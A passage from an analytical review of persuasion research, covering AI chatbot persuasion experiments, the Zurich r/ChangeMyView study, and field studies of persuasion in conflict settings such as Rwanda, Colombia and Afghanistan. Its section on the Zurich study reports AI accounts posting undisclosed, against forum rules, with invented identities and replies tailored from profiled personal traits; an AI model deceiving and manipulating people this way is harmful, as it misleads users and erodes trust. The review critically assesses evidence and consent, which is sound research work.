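The election results are much weaker evidence. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and a four-point polling error would hide a one-point effect. Polls also reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken. The AI-made adverts are also a poor test of chatbots because they are not conversations. The evidence on propaganda is limited because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects.

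Linch (2026) draws a milder conclusion from similar evidence in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places the overall persuasive ability of current AI somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. But experiments may understate what the models can do, Linch adds, because ethical and practical constraints stop researchers from using them fully. In a later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI influence could soon exceed the human range. That claim is about future systems, so it is compatible with Tadepalli's view of 2026.

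Free Systems argues that small percentages can still matter. Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 per cent of what users saw, but that did not settle the argument about the company's effect on democracy. One reader of the article suggests that people who look up a political question are often unsure of their view, so the answer may influence them more than it would someone who was shown the same text by a researcher. Neither the survey experiments nor the basic income study tests that idea, because researchers chose the topic in both. To test it, researchers could wait until users ask about a ballot measure and then randomly vary which arguments the chatbot puts first.

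### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Linch's main example of AI persuasion outside the laboratory is an unpublished experiment by a team at the University of Zurich. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the team used AI accounts to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team did not tell users or the forum's volunteer moderators, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-written comments. In one version, a second model guessed traits such as the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to appeal to that person.

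The AI accounts also used invented identities. Linch lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

On this forum, people publicly credit comments that have changed their view. By that measure, the AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users, according to Linch. In an earlier internal test by OpenAI, paid raters had put arguments by GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, because forum users acknowledged a change of mind while the raters judged how good an argument was. The comparison with human users was not randomised, because people choose which posts to answer. And since everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments, the result shows little about persuading people who have not. The AI accounts also used invented identities. Someone may be persuaded by an argument about sexual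 violence because the writer claims to have survived it, and that effect cannot be separated from the quality of the argument in these data.

The team informed the moderators only after it had finished collecting data. In April 2025 the moderators told the forum's users and complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that the experiment could be realistic only if people didn't know about it, and that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them. They decided not to publish after the criticism continued.

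People who know a comment comes from an AI experiment may read it differently, so the argument about realism has some merit. But researchers can get consent without revealing everything. Participants in the basic income study agreed to take part and knew they might encounter persuasive information. They did not know the subject, or whether their chatbot had hidden instructions. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. The researchers set up alerts for sensitive exchanges, and in the social media test they told the chatbot to stop arguing if anyone seemed distressed.

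Telling people this much may have put them on guard. If it halved the covert effect, about as much as the strongest warning did in earlier experiments, the effect without it would have been 0.068 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation with people who had received the same information, so asking for consent would have made little difference to the answer to this question.

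Consent is harder to obtain on a public forum because anyone can read a reply. A rape survivor who came across the invented testimony was affected by the Zurich experiment without having posted. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by getting the moderators' agreement first, banning invented identities, and replying only to members who have agreed to receive some AI-written comments over the following months without being told which ones.

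## What persuasion studies in conflict settings have found

Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their field experiment because few Americans have firm views on it. Researchers who study wars and divided societies have instead tried to change firm views of an enemy, a former guerrilla or a foreign army, often among participants who have lost relatives to the violence. The messages in their studies came from people rather than language models: radio actors, doorstep interviewers, volunteers sending emails and the parents of abducted child soldiers.

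Some of these studies are randomised field experiments, in which researchers chose at random which people or places received a message. Others are natural experiments, which rely on chance differences in who received it, such as those caused by hills that block a radio signal. Researchers can use natural experiments to study wartime broadcasts, which armies would not let them randomise. But the results are reliable only if places with and without the signal were otherwise similar.

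### A radio drama in Rwanda

The radio station RTLM encouraged the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. Because censorship ruled out direct mention of ethnic groups, the story followed two fictional communities whose quarrel mirrored the history of Hutus and Tutsis. Wise characters explained how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fell in love and started a youth coalition for peace.

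In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested the drama in a randomised field experiment with 480 adults from 12 communities. She matched the communities into six pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, in the communal spaces where people usually gathered to listen. A larger team then interviewed everyone.

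The drama's makers mainly wanted to change beliefs, but they failed. Listeners were no more likely than the control group to believe that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it, and slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions, they also blamed violence on "evil people" more often than the control group (17.4 against 4.9 per cent), although the drama contradicted that view. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through. Sixty-nine per cent of participants had lost at least one relative in 1994, and many insisted that the violence had come without warning, despite the drama's message.

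Social norms, meaning people's ideas of what others do or what one should do, changed more. A year of the drama lowered the chance that someone would advise their children to marry within their own group to about 40 per cent, for someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences. Their reported empathy for prisoners, survivors, poor people and political leaders was slightly higher, by 0.11 on a four-point scale.

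To observe behaviour, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and a set of cassettes at a farewell party, then noted how people decided to share them. In the control communities, someone usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority, and everyone agreed. Only one person or group across the six control communities raised an alternative, while the drama's listeners raised seven. The listeners also made seven comments about their ability to cooperate, compared with one in the control communities.

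The contrast is striking but comes from very few conversations. The drama's listeners dissented more in four of the six pairs, and the other two tied. If the drama had no effect and each of those four pairs was equally likely to go either way, its listeners would dissent more in all four one time in 16. Paluck calculates a probability of only 2 per cent for the results on dissent and cooperation together, but six pairs are still too few for a firm conclusion about behaviour.

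The contrast between norms and beliefs also depends on how Paluck sorted the questions. The norm questions included whether it is naive to trust people and what participants tell their own children about marriage. Many psychologists would call the first an attitude and the second a report of behaviour. Answers to the one question that was plainly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, did not change significantly. The safer conclusion is that the drama changed what listeners thought they should do, but not what they believed about the causes of violence.

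### Encouraging people to talk

The Rwandan groups had talked about the drama without prompting, and Paluck suspected that this was part of the reason it worked. People who listen in a group learn what the programme recommends, as they would alone, but they also learn that their neighbours have heard it and whether they approve. If discussion did contribute, encouraging more of it should increase the effect.

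*Is it better not to talk?* (Paluck, 2010) reports a yearlong randomised field experiment in eastern Congo. Every region in the study received a radio soap opera about relations between groups, and a random half also received a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss the conflict and consider tolerant opinions and the other side's perspective. Talk show listeners discussed more than people who heard only the soap opera, but they were also more intolerant, thought more about their grievances, and were less willing to help community members they disliked.

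Both groups heard the soap opera, so the experiment measures the harm done by the talk show but not whether the soap opera helped. One likely cause of the harm is that discussion can exaggerate the views a group already holds. A host can ask people to consider the other side but can't control what neighbours say after the programme ends. Rwanda may have been an easier place for discussion because the law discouraged people from airing ethnic grievances in public, though this is a guess.

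Later research in the same part of Congo was only a little more encouraging. *Do mass media interventions effectively promote peace in contexts of ongoing violence?* describes a field experiment with 1,522 people in North and South Kivu. Researchers prompted some of them to think about a peace drama before answering questions. The prompt made people more aware that other groups had suffered too, and less inclined to keep their distance from those groups. But the overall results were mixed, and a reminder just before a questionnaire is a weak test of what a year of listening would do.

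### Exaggerating people's own views

Israeli researchers have tried to change people's views by exaggerating them, rather than by arguing against them as most persuaders do. *The paradoxical brain* explains this method, called paradoxical thinking, with two leading questions for Jewish Israelis who take a hard line on the conflict with the Palestinians. A conventional persuader might ask why the Israeli army often acts immorally, and meet strong resistance. A paradoxical persuader would instead ask why it is an absolute fact, beyond all question, that the army is the most moral in the world. The exaggeration is meant to unsettle people who hold a milder version of the same view, so that they reconsider it themselves.

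Hameiri, Porat and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, tested a long campaign of such messages around the 2013 Israeli election. People who received the campaign expressed more conciliatory attitudes, especially those in the political centre or on the right. They were also more likely to vote for parties that favoured a peaceful settlement, though this result relies on self-reports. A year after the campaign, in one of the longest follow-ups in conflict research, their attitudes were still more conciliatory.

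For *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* (2016), Hameiri and colleagues then tried the idea across a small, largely right-wing and religious city in central Israel during a period of widespread violence. They spread messages through online adverts, billboards and flyers for six weeks. Bownds (2016), a blog post about the research, reproduces one of the scripts, which suggests that Israelis want peace but probably need the conflict more, since without it a well-known military correspondent might have to report on a baby hippo at the safari park.

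Jacobs reports in *Can Paradoxical Thinking Promote Peace?* that the researchers surveyed 215 residents of the city and 320 people from nearby areas before and after the campaign. The most hawkish residents softened their views. The researchers call the study a randomised field experiment, but they randomly chose only the people to survey. The campaign ran in a single city, so anything else that happened there during those six weeks could also have changed residents' views. Surveying people beforehand removes fixed differences between the city and its neighbours, which makes the result more credible than a single survey would, but the evidence is still weaker than if the researchers had randomly assigned the campaign among many cities.

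A gentler approach had less effect in the same conflict. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which Jewish Israelis learned about either the peace process in Northern Ireland or tourism there. Those who learned about the peace process became more likely to think that conflicts can change and less likely to see their own as unique. They did not become more hopeful, and their support for conciliatory policies did not consistently rise. The effects were often stronger on the left and in the centre than on the right, the reverse of the pattern in the paradoxical campaigns. No experiment described here compared the two approaches directly, so the difference in results could also come from the length of the campaigns or the year they were run.

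### Former fighters in Colombia

In Colombia, a short video had an effect that lasted for months. The FARC, a guerrilla army, signed a peace agreement with the government in 2016, and thousands of its members then had to return to civilian life among people who feared them. For *Exposure to a Media Intervention Helps Promote Peace in Colombia*, Bruneau, Casas and colleagues (2022) identified the beliefs most closely linked to opposition to peace, then made videos that challenged them. One was five minutes long and featured interviews with former fighters.

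Colombians who saw the video saw ex-combatants as more human and were more supportive of peace and of letting ex-combatants rejoin society. The researchers found the same effects in a second, independent sample. The effects lasted at least three months, and viewers also gave more to organisations that help ex-combatants.

The video seems to have worked by weakening the belief that ex-combatants are unwilling or unable to change, more than by increasing empathy or reducing dislike. This conclusion comes from a mediation analysis and has the same weakness as the earlier analyses of trust in chatbots, since viewers may have revised that belief because they had already warmed to the people in the video. In Kellogg Insight's *How Former Enemies Can Develop Trust*, Nour Kteily, one of the researchers, calls the result "proof of principle" and warns against assuming that a five-minute video could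 solve the problem.

### How a change of mind travels through a village

In *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees*, Larson and Lewis (2024) followed what happened when people who changed their minds in a study went home to others who had not. The study took place in four villages in north-western Uganda, a region that hosts hundreds of thousands of refugees from South Sudan. Relations between villagers and refugees are often tense, and an attack in 2020 killed more than ten refugees. But about a third of the participants had once been refugees themselves.

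In the 2021 experiment, researchers surveyed 521 households and randomly chose a little over half to also have a 10 to 15 minute conversation, modelled on the doorstep canvassing in Miami. An interviewer told the story of one South Sudanese refugee, invited the villager to see things from the refugee's point of view, and listened to objections without judging them. Six questions measured attitudes on a scale from 6 to 30.

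The average score rose from 22.6 to 25.1, a gain of 2.5 points, or about 10 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. Two to three weeks later, the gain had shrunk to 1.1 points. Right after the conversation, 66 per cent of people were warmer towards refugees, 20 per cent had not changed and 14 per cent were colder. Over the following weeks, some people who had warmed became warmer still, and others ended up colder than they had started.

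Larson and Lewis attribute much of this later movement to other villagers. More than half of the participants, including many in the control group, remembered talking about refugees with a neighbour since the first visit. Before the conversations began, the researchers had asked each household whom its members visited, ate with, borrowed money from and consulted about rumours. They used the answers to map the village's social ties, and measured the distance between two households by the number of links between them.

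Households close to someone whom the conversation had strongly persuaded ended up warmer towards refugees, while those close to someone who had reacted badly ended up colder. Each extra link of distance was associated with a score about 0.8 points lower in the first case and about 0.8 points higher in the second. These differences are large compared with the average lasting gain of 1.1 points. A few people who react badly could undo much of a programme's benefit, particularly if they have many friends.

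Nobody assigned the friendships at random, though, and friends tend to resemble each other. Larson and Lewis adjusted for each person's starting attitude, but a single questionnaire measures it imprecisely. If friends already think alike, a neighbour's score gives some extra information about a person's real view, so it could predict the person's later answers even if the two never spoke. The researchers also looked at attitudes right after the conversation, before anyone could talk to a neighbour, and found no link with the network. This makes it more convincing that talking to neighbours influenced attitudes, but it cannot fully settle the matter because answers from the same interview share the same passing mood. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and they intended the study as a trial run for a larger one.

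The control households warmed too. If they warmed because persuaded neighbours talked to them, they were no longer a proper control group. Suppose that after three weeks treated households are 1.1 points warmer and control households are 0.7 points warmer, and that the control group's change is entirely due to spillover. Subtracting the control group's change, as is usual, would give an effect of 0.4 points and miss most of the benefit. If the control group warmed because of news or the repeated questions instead, 0.4 points would be correct. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning whole villages, so that some have no treated households.

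### Emails to Russians

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, volunteers sent millions of emails, texts and comments to ordinary Russians to get around state censorship. In *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns*, Minson, Erlich and colleagues (2026) worked with one of the volunteer groups, Mail2Ru, to test which emails were effective. Behavioural science experts wrote messages inviting Russians to watch an uncensored video about the invasion. The researchers randomly assigned about 260,000 recipients to one of eleven such messages or to one of two control conditions.

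Most of the experts' messages did no better than the controls, but the best nearly doubled engagement with the video. When researchers test many messages, part of the best one's lead may be due to luck. Even if none of the eleven messages worked, and assuming the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significantly better than a control would be 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24 per cent. Minson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the best message six months later, and it again did better.

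The second experiment shows that the message still worked in a later stage of the war, but not that any reader's opinion stayed changed for six months. In McGuire's and Zaller's accounts, engagement with a video is an early step in persuasion. "Nearly doubled" is also only a ratio. If the rate rose from 1 per cent to almost 2, for example, about one more person in every hundred would see the video. That could still be worthwhile, because sending another million emails costs very little.

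In a third study, researchers looked at why the winner had succeeded and found what they call initial evidence that openness and respect towards opposing views help. A researcher who helped rewrite Mail2Ru's emails had described the same approach in TIME. The researcher wrote that people who come across a dangerous falsehood usually want to make the strongest argument they can, but that this is more likely to provoke resistance than to start a conversation. The rewritten messages were short and clear, looked for common ground, and gave the reader something specific to do. Most of the expert messages in the experiment still failed, so knowing the research on persuasion did not guarantee an effective email.

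### A radio mast in Afghanistan

Sonin and Wright (2021), in *Information Operations Increase Civilian Security Cooperation*, studied persuasion in an area that the Taliban had held until 2010. In September of that year, American forces in Garmser, a district in Helmand province, installed a small radio station at one of their outposts. It broadcast news and messages that warned of roadside bombs and urged people to cooperate with local security forces. The Americans had coordinated these messages with community leaders.

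In a natural experiment, Sonin and Wright compared areas that could receive the signal with areas that could not, before and after the broadcasts began. Where people could hear the station, they gave more tips about bombs, and security forces neutralized more bombs.

The results changed little after adjusting for arrests, local aid projects and troop patrols, which might have increased in the same places and produced more tips themselves. An accident allowed another check. The first mast was too short for the signal to get beyond the outpost's walls, and nobody replaced it until the end of October. Tips rose only once the taller mast was working. There was also no effect in a ring just outside the station's range.

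Why would people act on a message from a station they knew to be on one side of the war? Sonin and Wright answer with a model in which listeners know that the station is slanted but still find it informative. Suppose a villager thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government is willing and able to deal with a bomb if someone reports it. The station always says so when it is true, and also says so 40 per cent of the time when it is false. After hearing the claim, the villager should believe it with probability

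0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52.

If the station made the claim every time, true or not, the probability would stay at 0.3 and nobody would have a reason to listen. A propagandist who wants to persuade rational listeners therefore has to tell the truth sometimes.

The data do not test this model directly. A simpler explanation is that the broadcasts reminded people of the danger and told them what to do about it. A villager might report a bomb beside the road to the market without thinking any better of the government. The increase in tips is strong evidence that people changed their behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they became more loyal.

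### Calling fighters home

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda, recruited by abducting children and forced many of them to kill people they knew. Uganda offered the fighters an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Radio stations began broadcasting messages from parents who promised forgiveness, former fighters who described their new lives, and officials who explained how to surrender safely.

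Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2017), in *The Reach of Radio*, used a natural experiment to estimate the effects of these broadcasts between 2008 and 2015, when 19 stations carried them across four countries. They divided the region into squares 14 kilometres wide, compared squares where hills blocked the signal with squares that received it, and followed each square as stations expanded. According to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), the published estimate is that the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned from the group, about one in seven.

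These totals depend heavily on the researchers' methods. An earlier version of the paper attributed 520 returns and at least 2,222 fewer deaths to the broadcasts, roughly double the later figures. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. The earlier version also reported that the broadcasts led the remaining fighters to loot more, apparently to survive with fewer people.

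The broadcasts had an easier task than most propaganda because many listeners had never chosen to join and only had to be convinced that they could leave and survive. The broadcasts also had more effect when cotton prices were high and less when groundnut prices were high, although the researchers could not determine why.

### Beliefs, norms and behaviour

These studies do not support a general rule that norms are easier to change than beliefs. In Rwanda, ideas about proper conduct changed but beliefs about violence did not. In Colombia, a belief about former fighters changed, and support for peace rose with it. In the Northern Ireland experiments, Jewish Israelis changed their beliefs about conflicts in general, but their support for concessions hardly rose.

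Differences in the kind of belief may explain much of this. *New Dawn* contradicted people's own memories of 1994. The Colombian video gave viewers new information about people most of them had probably never met, which removed a specific objection to living alongside them. An Israeli who learns that peace came to Belfast still does not know whether a concession would be safe. A persuader may therefore do best to find the belief that underlies someone's opposition, as Bruneau and colleagues tried to do, and to check that the person has no first-hand experience that contradicts the message.

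Behaviour often changed without evidence that attitudes had changed. The studies from Afghanistan and central Africa counted tips about bombs and returning fighters. The messages told people how to do something that many may already have wanted to do. Similarly, in the petition study, most of the extra signatures gained by chatbots came from people who already supported the cause.

### Repetition, familiar voices and tone

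Many of the campaigns repeated their message for weeks or years, which gave it more chances to reach people and may explain some of their success. The best evidence on repetition comes from the rebel broadcasts, because some places were within range of several stations and received more airtime. In the earlier version of their paper, Armand and colleagues found that a little airtime had almost no effect, while more than an hour a day reduced deaths by nearly 15 per cent. But a five-minute video in Colombia had effects that lasted at least three months, and repetition did not make up for a bad message in Congo, where a year of the talk show did harm.

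These campaigns also often used local voices. Rwandan writers filled *New Dawn* with proverbs and village routines, the Americans in Garmser consulted community leaders, and parents spoke to their own children in the rebel army. But none of these studies compared the same message from a local and a foreign speaker, so they cannot show how much the voice contributed. *Can Appeals for Peace Promote Tolerance and Mitigate Support for Extremism?* (2022), an experiment with adolescents in Burkina Faso, adds to doubts about common peace-building measures, including promoting moderate religious leaders as trustworthy messengers.

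A respectful tone has somewhat better support. It fits the evidence from the Russian emails, and the Ugandan interviewers also took care not to judge. The paradoxical campaigns are a possible exception, because they set out to unsettle people and sometimes mocked them, but even they never told hard-liners that their values were wrong and left them to draw the conclusion themselves. People on one side of a conflict may tolerate teasing or questions, and become defensive mainly when an outsider accuses them. An experiment could test this by giving hawkish participants the same facts in a respectful, accusing or exaggerated form.

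### Who reacted badly

Backlash in Congo was strong enough that the talk show did more harm than good on average. In Uganda, attitudes improved on average, but one person in seven became colder. Some of those people may have answered a little differently the second time without any real change in attitude, but their apparent influence on their neighbours suggests that at least some of the reactions were real.

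A message can also affect people it was not meant for. Sonin and Wright cite research on Serbian radio, whose nationalist programmes were aimed at Serbs but reached listeners across the border in Croatia. Croatians who received the signal became more hostile to Serbs. A study of only the intended listeners would have missed this effect.

### How few studies waited

| Place | Design | People or places compared | When researchers measured the effect | Result |
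|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Randomised field experiment | 480 people in 12 communities | At the end of a year of listening | Norms and some behaviour changed; beliefs mostly did not |
| Eastern Congo | Randomised field experiment | Broadcast regions with and without a talk show | After a year of broadcasts | More discussion, less tolerance |
| Uganda | Randomised field experiment | 521 households in 4 villages | Immediately and after 2 to 3 weeks | 2.5 points warmer, then 1.1, on a scale from 6 to 30 |
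| Russia | Randomised field experiment | About 260,000 email recipients | When people received the email | Best message nearly doubled engagement with a video |
| Colombia | Experiment with a short video | Viewers and non-viewers in two samples | Up to 3 months later | More support for peace, more donations |
| Israel, 2013 election | Field study | People with and without the campaign | Up to a year later | More conciliatory attitudes |
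| Israel, during violence | Comparison of one city with nearby areas | 215 residents and 320 neighbours | Before and after a 6-week campaign | The most hawkish residents softened |
| Afghanistan | Natural experiment | Areas with and without a radio signal | During the broadcasts, 2010 to 2011 | More bomb tips, more bombs made safe |
| Central Africa | Natural experiment | Squares of land with stronger and weaker signals | During the broadcasts, 2008 to 2015 | About one in seven returns due to radio |

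Only the Colombian study and the first Israeli one measured people's attitudes several months after the messages had stopped. The Rwandan experiment lasted a year, but its participants were still hearing new episodes every month, so it shows the effect of continued exposure, not how long that effect lasts after exposure ends. The studies of radio stations in Afghanistan and central Africa have the same limitation.

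Both of the longer follow-ups found that the change had lasted, which looks better than chatbots' record on British policy. But two studies are too few for a firm comparison, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a lasting effect than studies that don't. Following people up is also harder in a conflict because they move or flee, and a single attack between two surveys can shift opinion more than any campaign. Even with an untreated control group, researchers can't tell whether the campaign's effect would have lasted in quieter times.

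## Deciding what carries over from conflict settings to language models

The messages in the conflict studies came from people, so readers can only infer whether a chatbot would do as well. They can easily assume too much from a striking result, or dismiss a useful one because war seems unlike anything else.

### A procedure for judging transfer

The first step is to state the finding no more broadly than the study supports. For example, the radio station in Garmser led to more tips about bombs, which is a much narrower claim than saying it won people over to the government.

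The next step is to compare the original study with the planned use on six features: the people, the message, the sender, the means of delivery, the outcome and the surroundings. This includes asking whether each difference would change the effect, in which direction, and what evidence there is for that. Counting similarities doesn't help, because a single difference can remove the effect.

The last step is to decide how much of the finding carries over to language models. The size of an effect rarely does, but its direction may if none of the differences between the two settings is likely to reverse it. Sometimes all that carries over is an idea worth testing.

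The table applies the procedure to two studies. The planned use in the first column is a chatbot that urges Afghan villagers to report bombs, and in the second, a chatbot that emails Russians about the war in Ukraine and answers their replies. The judgements are estimates because no experiment has tested either use.

| Feature | From the Garmser radio station to a chatbot | From the volunteers' emails to a chatbot |
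|---|---|---|
| People | Only villagers with a suitable phone, and perhaps only those who can read. Direction unclear. | Same recipients, but only those who reply have a conversation. They are probably easier to persuade. |
| Message | The same instructions, now in answer to questions. Probably a small difference. | New text for each person. It could inform better or make false claims. |
| Sender | A program instead of a station that consulted community leaders. Probably weaker. | A program instead of a volunteer. Matters mainly if readers know. |
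| Delivery | Villagers must start a chat, which may leave a record on the phone. Much weaker. | Unchanged for the first email. |
| Outcome | Unchanged if researchers count tips, but ratings would not predict them. | Engagement with a video does not show a change of opinion. |
| Surroundings | Works only where someone will come and remove the bomb. | A reply puts the person's views in writing, which may deter people. |

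The main obstacle for the Afghan chatbot is reaching people safely. Villagers could listen to the radio station without attracting attention, but a chat about bombs could put them in danger if the wrong person saw it on their phone. People who already want a danger removed may still only need to know how to report it. A chatbot could tell them how without changing their loyalties, but the radio study gives no basis for predicting how many would use it.

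The email study carries over better, at least for the first message. If a language model only drafts that email, almost everything stays the same, so a respectful tone will probably still help. The study did not test conversations, so it provides little evidence about what happens once the model also answers replies.

### Language models on subjects close to war

In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust and colleagues tested the same chatbot, a small open model from OpenAI, in two very different countries, Britain (554 people) and Kenya (250 people). Kenya hosts more than 600,000 refugees. Participants were randomly assigned to one of several conversations, including a roleplay in which the chatbot asked them to imagine fleeing their home or arriving at a border, and to describe what they thought and felt. The control group chatted about cats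 and dogs.

The roleplay raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 percentage points in Britain and 12.6 in Kenya. The gap between the countries could easily be due to chance, so the effect seems to have carried over. Correcting misconceptions with facts raised support by 6.9 points in Kenya and had no detectable effect in Britain, but this difference is also uncertain. General impressions of refugees, such as how trustworthy they seem, did not change significantly in either country. The Kenyan sample was unusual, since 88 per cent of participants were under 35 and all could take part online.

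A third experiment, again with 554 people in Britain, included a follow-up after two weeks. The table shows the effects of the roleplay.

| Outcome | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect after two weeks (pp, 95% interval) | Corrected p-value after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for helping refugees | 7.7 | 5.9 (−0.2 to 12.1) | 0.118 |
| Support for refugee policies | 7.6 | 9.6 (0.7 to 18.5) | 0.070 |

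Neither later effect is significant after the p-values are adjusted for testing four kinds of conversation, but this is poor evidence that the effects had faded. The estimate for policies was slightly higher than before, and both intervals are wide because the researchers asked for ratings only after the conversation and split the participants among six groups. Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that about 200 people per group would be enough to detect an effect on policies as large as the one they found.

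*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment on the war in Ukraine. In December 2024, 811 Americans who favored or opposed more support for Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued for keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The treatment group moved 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group did, equivalent to 6.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

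Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to confirm people's opinions and stop them from changing. This could exaggerate the effect, because some of the control group might otherwise have moved towards the middle. The exaggeration is probably small, since 84 per cent of the control group stayed exactly as far from the midpoint as before, and of the rest, some moved closer and others moved further away.

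The follow-up a month later was designed with unusual care so that participants would not connect it with the chatbot. It came from a different account, looked different and included unrelated questions. Seventy per cent took part, and the effect was still significant. But so few people clicked through to contact their representative in Congress that the experiment could not show whether the conversation had changed behaviour.

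Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, studied persuasion in Israel, a country with a long conflict, but did not ask about the conflict. They gave 200 people five Israeli policy questions in Hebrew, on topics including child allowances and a tax on fatty food. Some people discussed the questions with GPT-4 or another person on the messaging app Telegram, and others read paragraphs written by a person or the model. People changed 19 per cent of their yes-or-no answers after talking to the model and 24 per cent after talking to a person, which is not a significant difference. The study had no untreated group, so some of these changes may reflect inconsistent answering rather than persuasion. It does show that a model could hold this kind of discussion in Hebrew.

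None of these studies tested persuasion on people under attack. The Americans were thousands of miles from Ukraine, the British and Kenyan participants were judging people who had fled from somewhere else, and the Israelis were discussing domestic policy.

Two projects brought language technology to people directly involved in a conflict, but not to persuade them. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (2024), Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues assigned 128 Pashtun, Tajik and Hazara Afghans to online discussions, some of which had a conversational agent. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes the agent as a facilitator that used software to pick out the arguments in a discussion. Prejudice and anxiety fell, but the participants were also talking to each other, so the result does not show what a chatbot could do alone.

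Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They looked for statements that people on every side already supported, and used GPT-4 to word them clearly. At least 84 per cent of each side agreed with every final statement. The researchers did not try to change minds, and the participants had already chosen to work for peace. They present the work as a case study, with little opportunity for controlled comparisons.

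### When people distrust the sender

In a conflict, many people assume that a message from the other side is a lie. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, tested how such distrust changes the effect of an accusation. In October 2024 they surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that have not firmly sided with either Russia or the West. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court.

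People who read the American accusation were less likely than the control group to believe that Russian leaders had committed war crimes. The court's accusation had almost no effect on average, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. Belief rose by 2.8 points out of 100 among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, and fell by 3.0 among those who distrusted the court and had thought Russia guilty. Each change alone could be chance, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

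Chaudoin and Lim explain this with a model similar to the one for radio listeners in Garmser. If someone thinks there is a probability p that Russia is guilty, and that the accuser is right with probability a, then after the accusation

new belief = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

Suppose p is 0.6. Belief rises to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78 if the accuser is right 70 per cent of the time, and stays at 0.6 if the accuser is right half the time. It falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39 if the accuser is right only 30 per cent of the time. So ordinary doubt leaves belief unchanged, and a message backfires only if people think the sender is wrong more often than right.

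The real changes were far smaller than in this example, perhaps because people had been hearing such accusations for more than two years. The model also covers only claims made without evidence. The accusation was a single sentence, so people had little to judge except who was making it. A chatbot gives reasons that people can assess, which may be why a Chinese label made no detectable difference in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. That experiment did not involve an enemy, however, and a Ukrainian who hears that a chatbot is Russian may not consider its reasons at all.

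Accusations also changed how much people trusted the accuser. Trust in the United States as a source fell by about 1.5 points out of 100, while trust in the court rose. An already distrusted sender could therefore make its next message even less persuasive by making an accusation, and an experiment with a single conversation would not measure this effect.

Foreign backing does not always cause distrust. Radio Ndeke Luka relies on international donors and broadcasts in the Central African Republic, where people have good reason to be suspicious of foreigners. But Botzenhardt, Cardinaux and colleagues (2025), in *Why trust the media?*, report that 90 per cent of people in areas it covers name it among the stations they trust most. Fewer than 3 per cent name the state station, the UN station or the Russian-backed station. The figures come from surveys by Fondation Hirondelle, the station's parent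 organisation, so some people may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

Botzenhardt and colleagues also designed an experiment on why people trust the station, but they report no results from it. Listeners would hear one of two anonymous reports about driving in the rain, one specific and balanced and the other vague, then rate the report and the station that made it. That topic is a sensible choice because neither version could anger anyone. For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether careful reporting keeps people's trust when the news reflects badly on their own side.

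### Opinions people hide

Where criticising a war can lead to prison, people may not tell an interviewer what they think. If the treatment and control groups hide their opinions equally, this mostly makes an effect harder to detect. But a conversation can also make people more willing to speak openly, which looks like persuasion.

Suppose 40 per cent of people privately want peace talks. In the control group, half of the people who want talks admit it, so the survey records 20 per cent support. In the group that talks to a chatbot, nobody changes their mind, but the chatbot's friendly tone encourages three-quarters of those who want talks to say so. The survey records 30 per cent support in that group, an apparent effect of 10 points.

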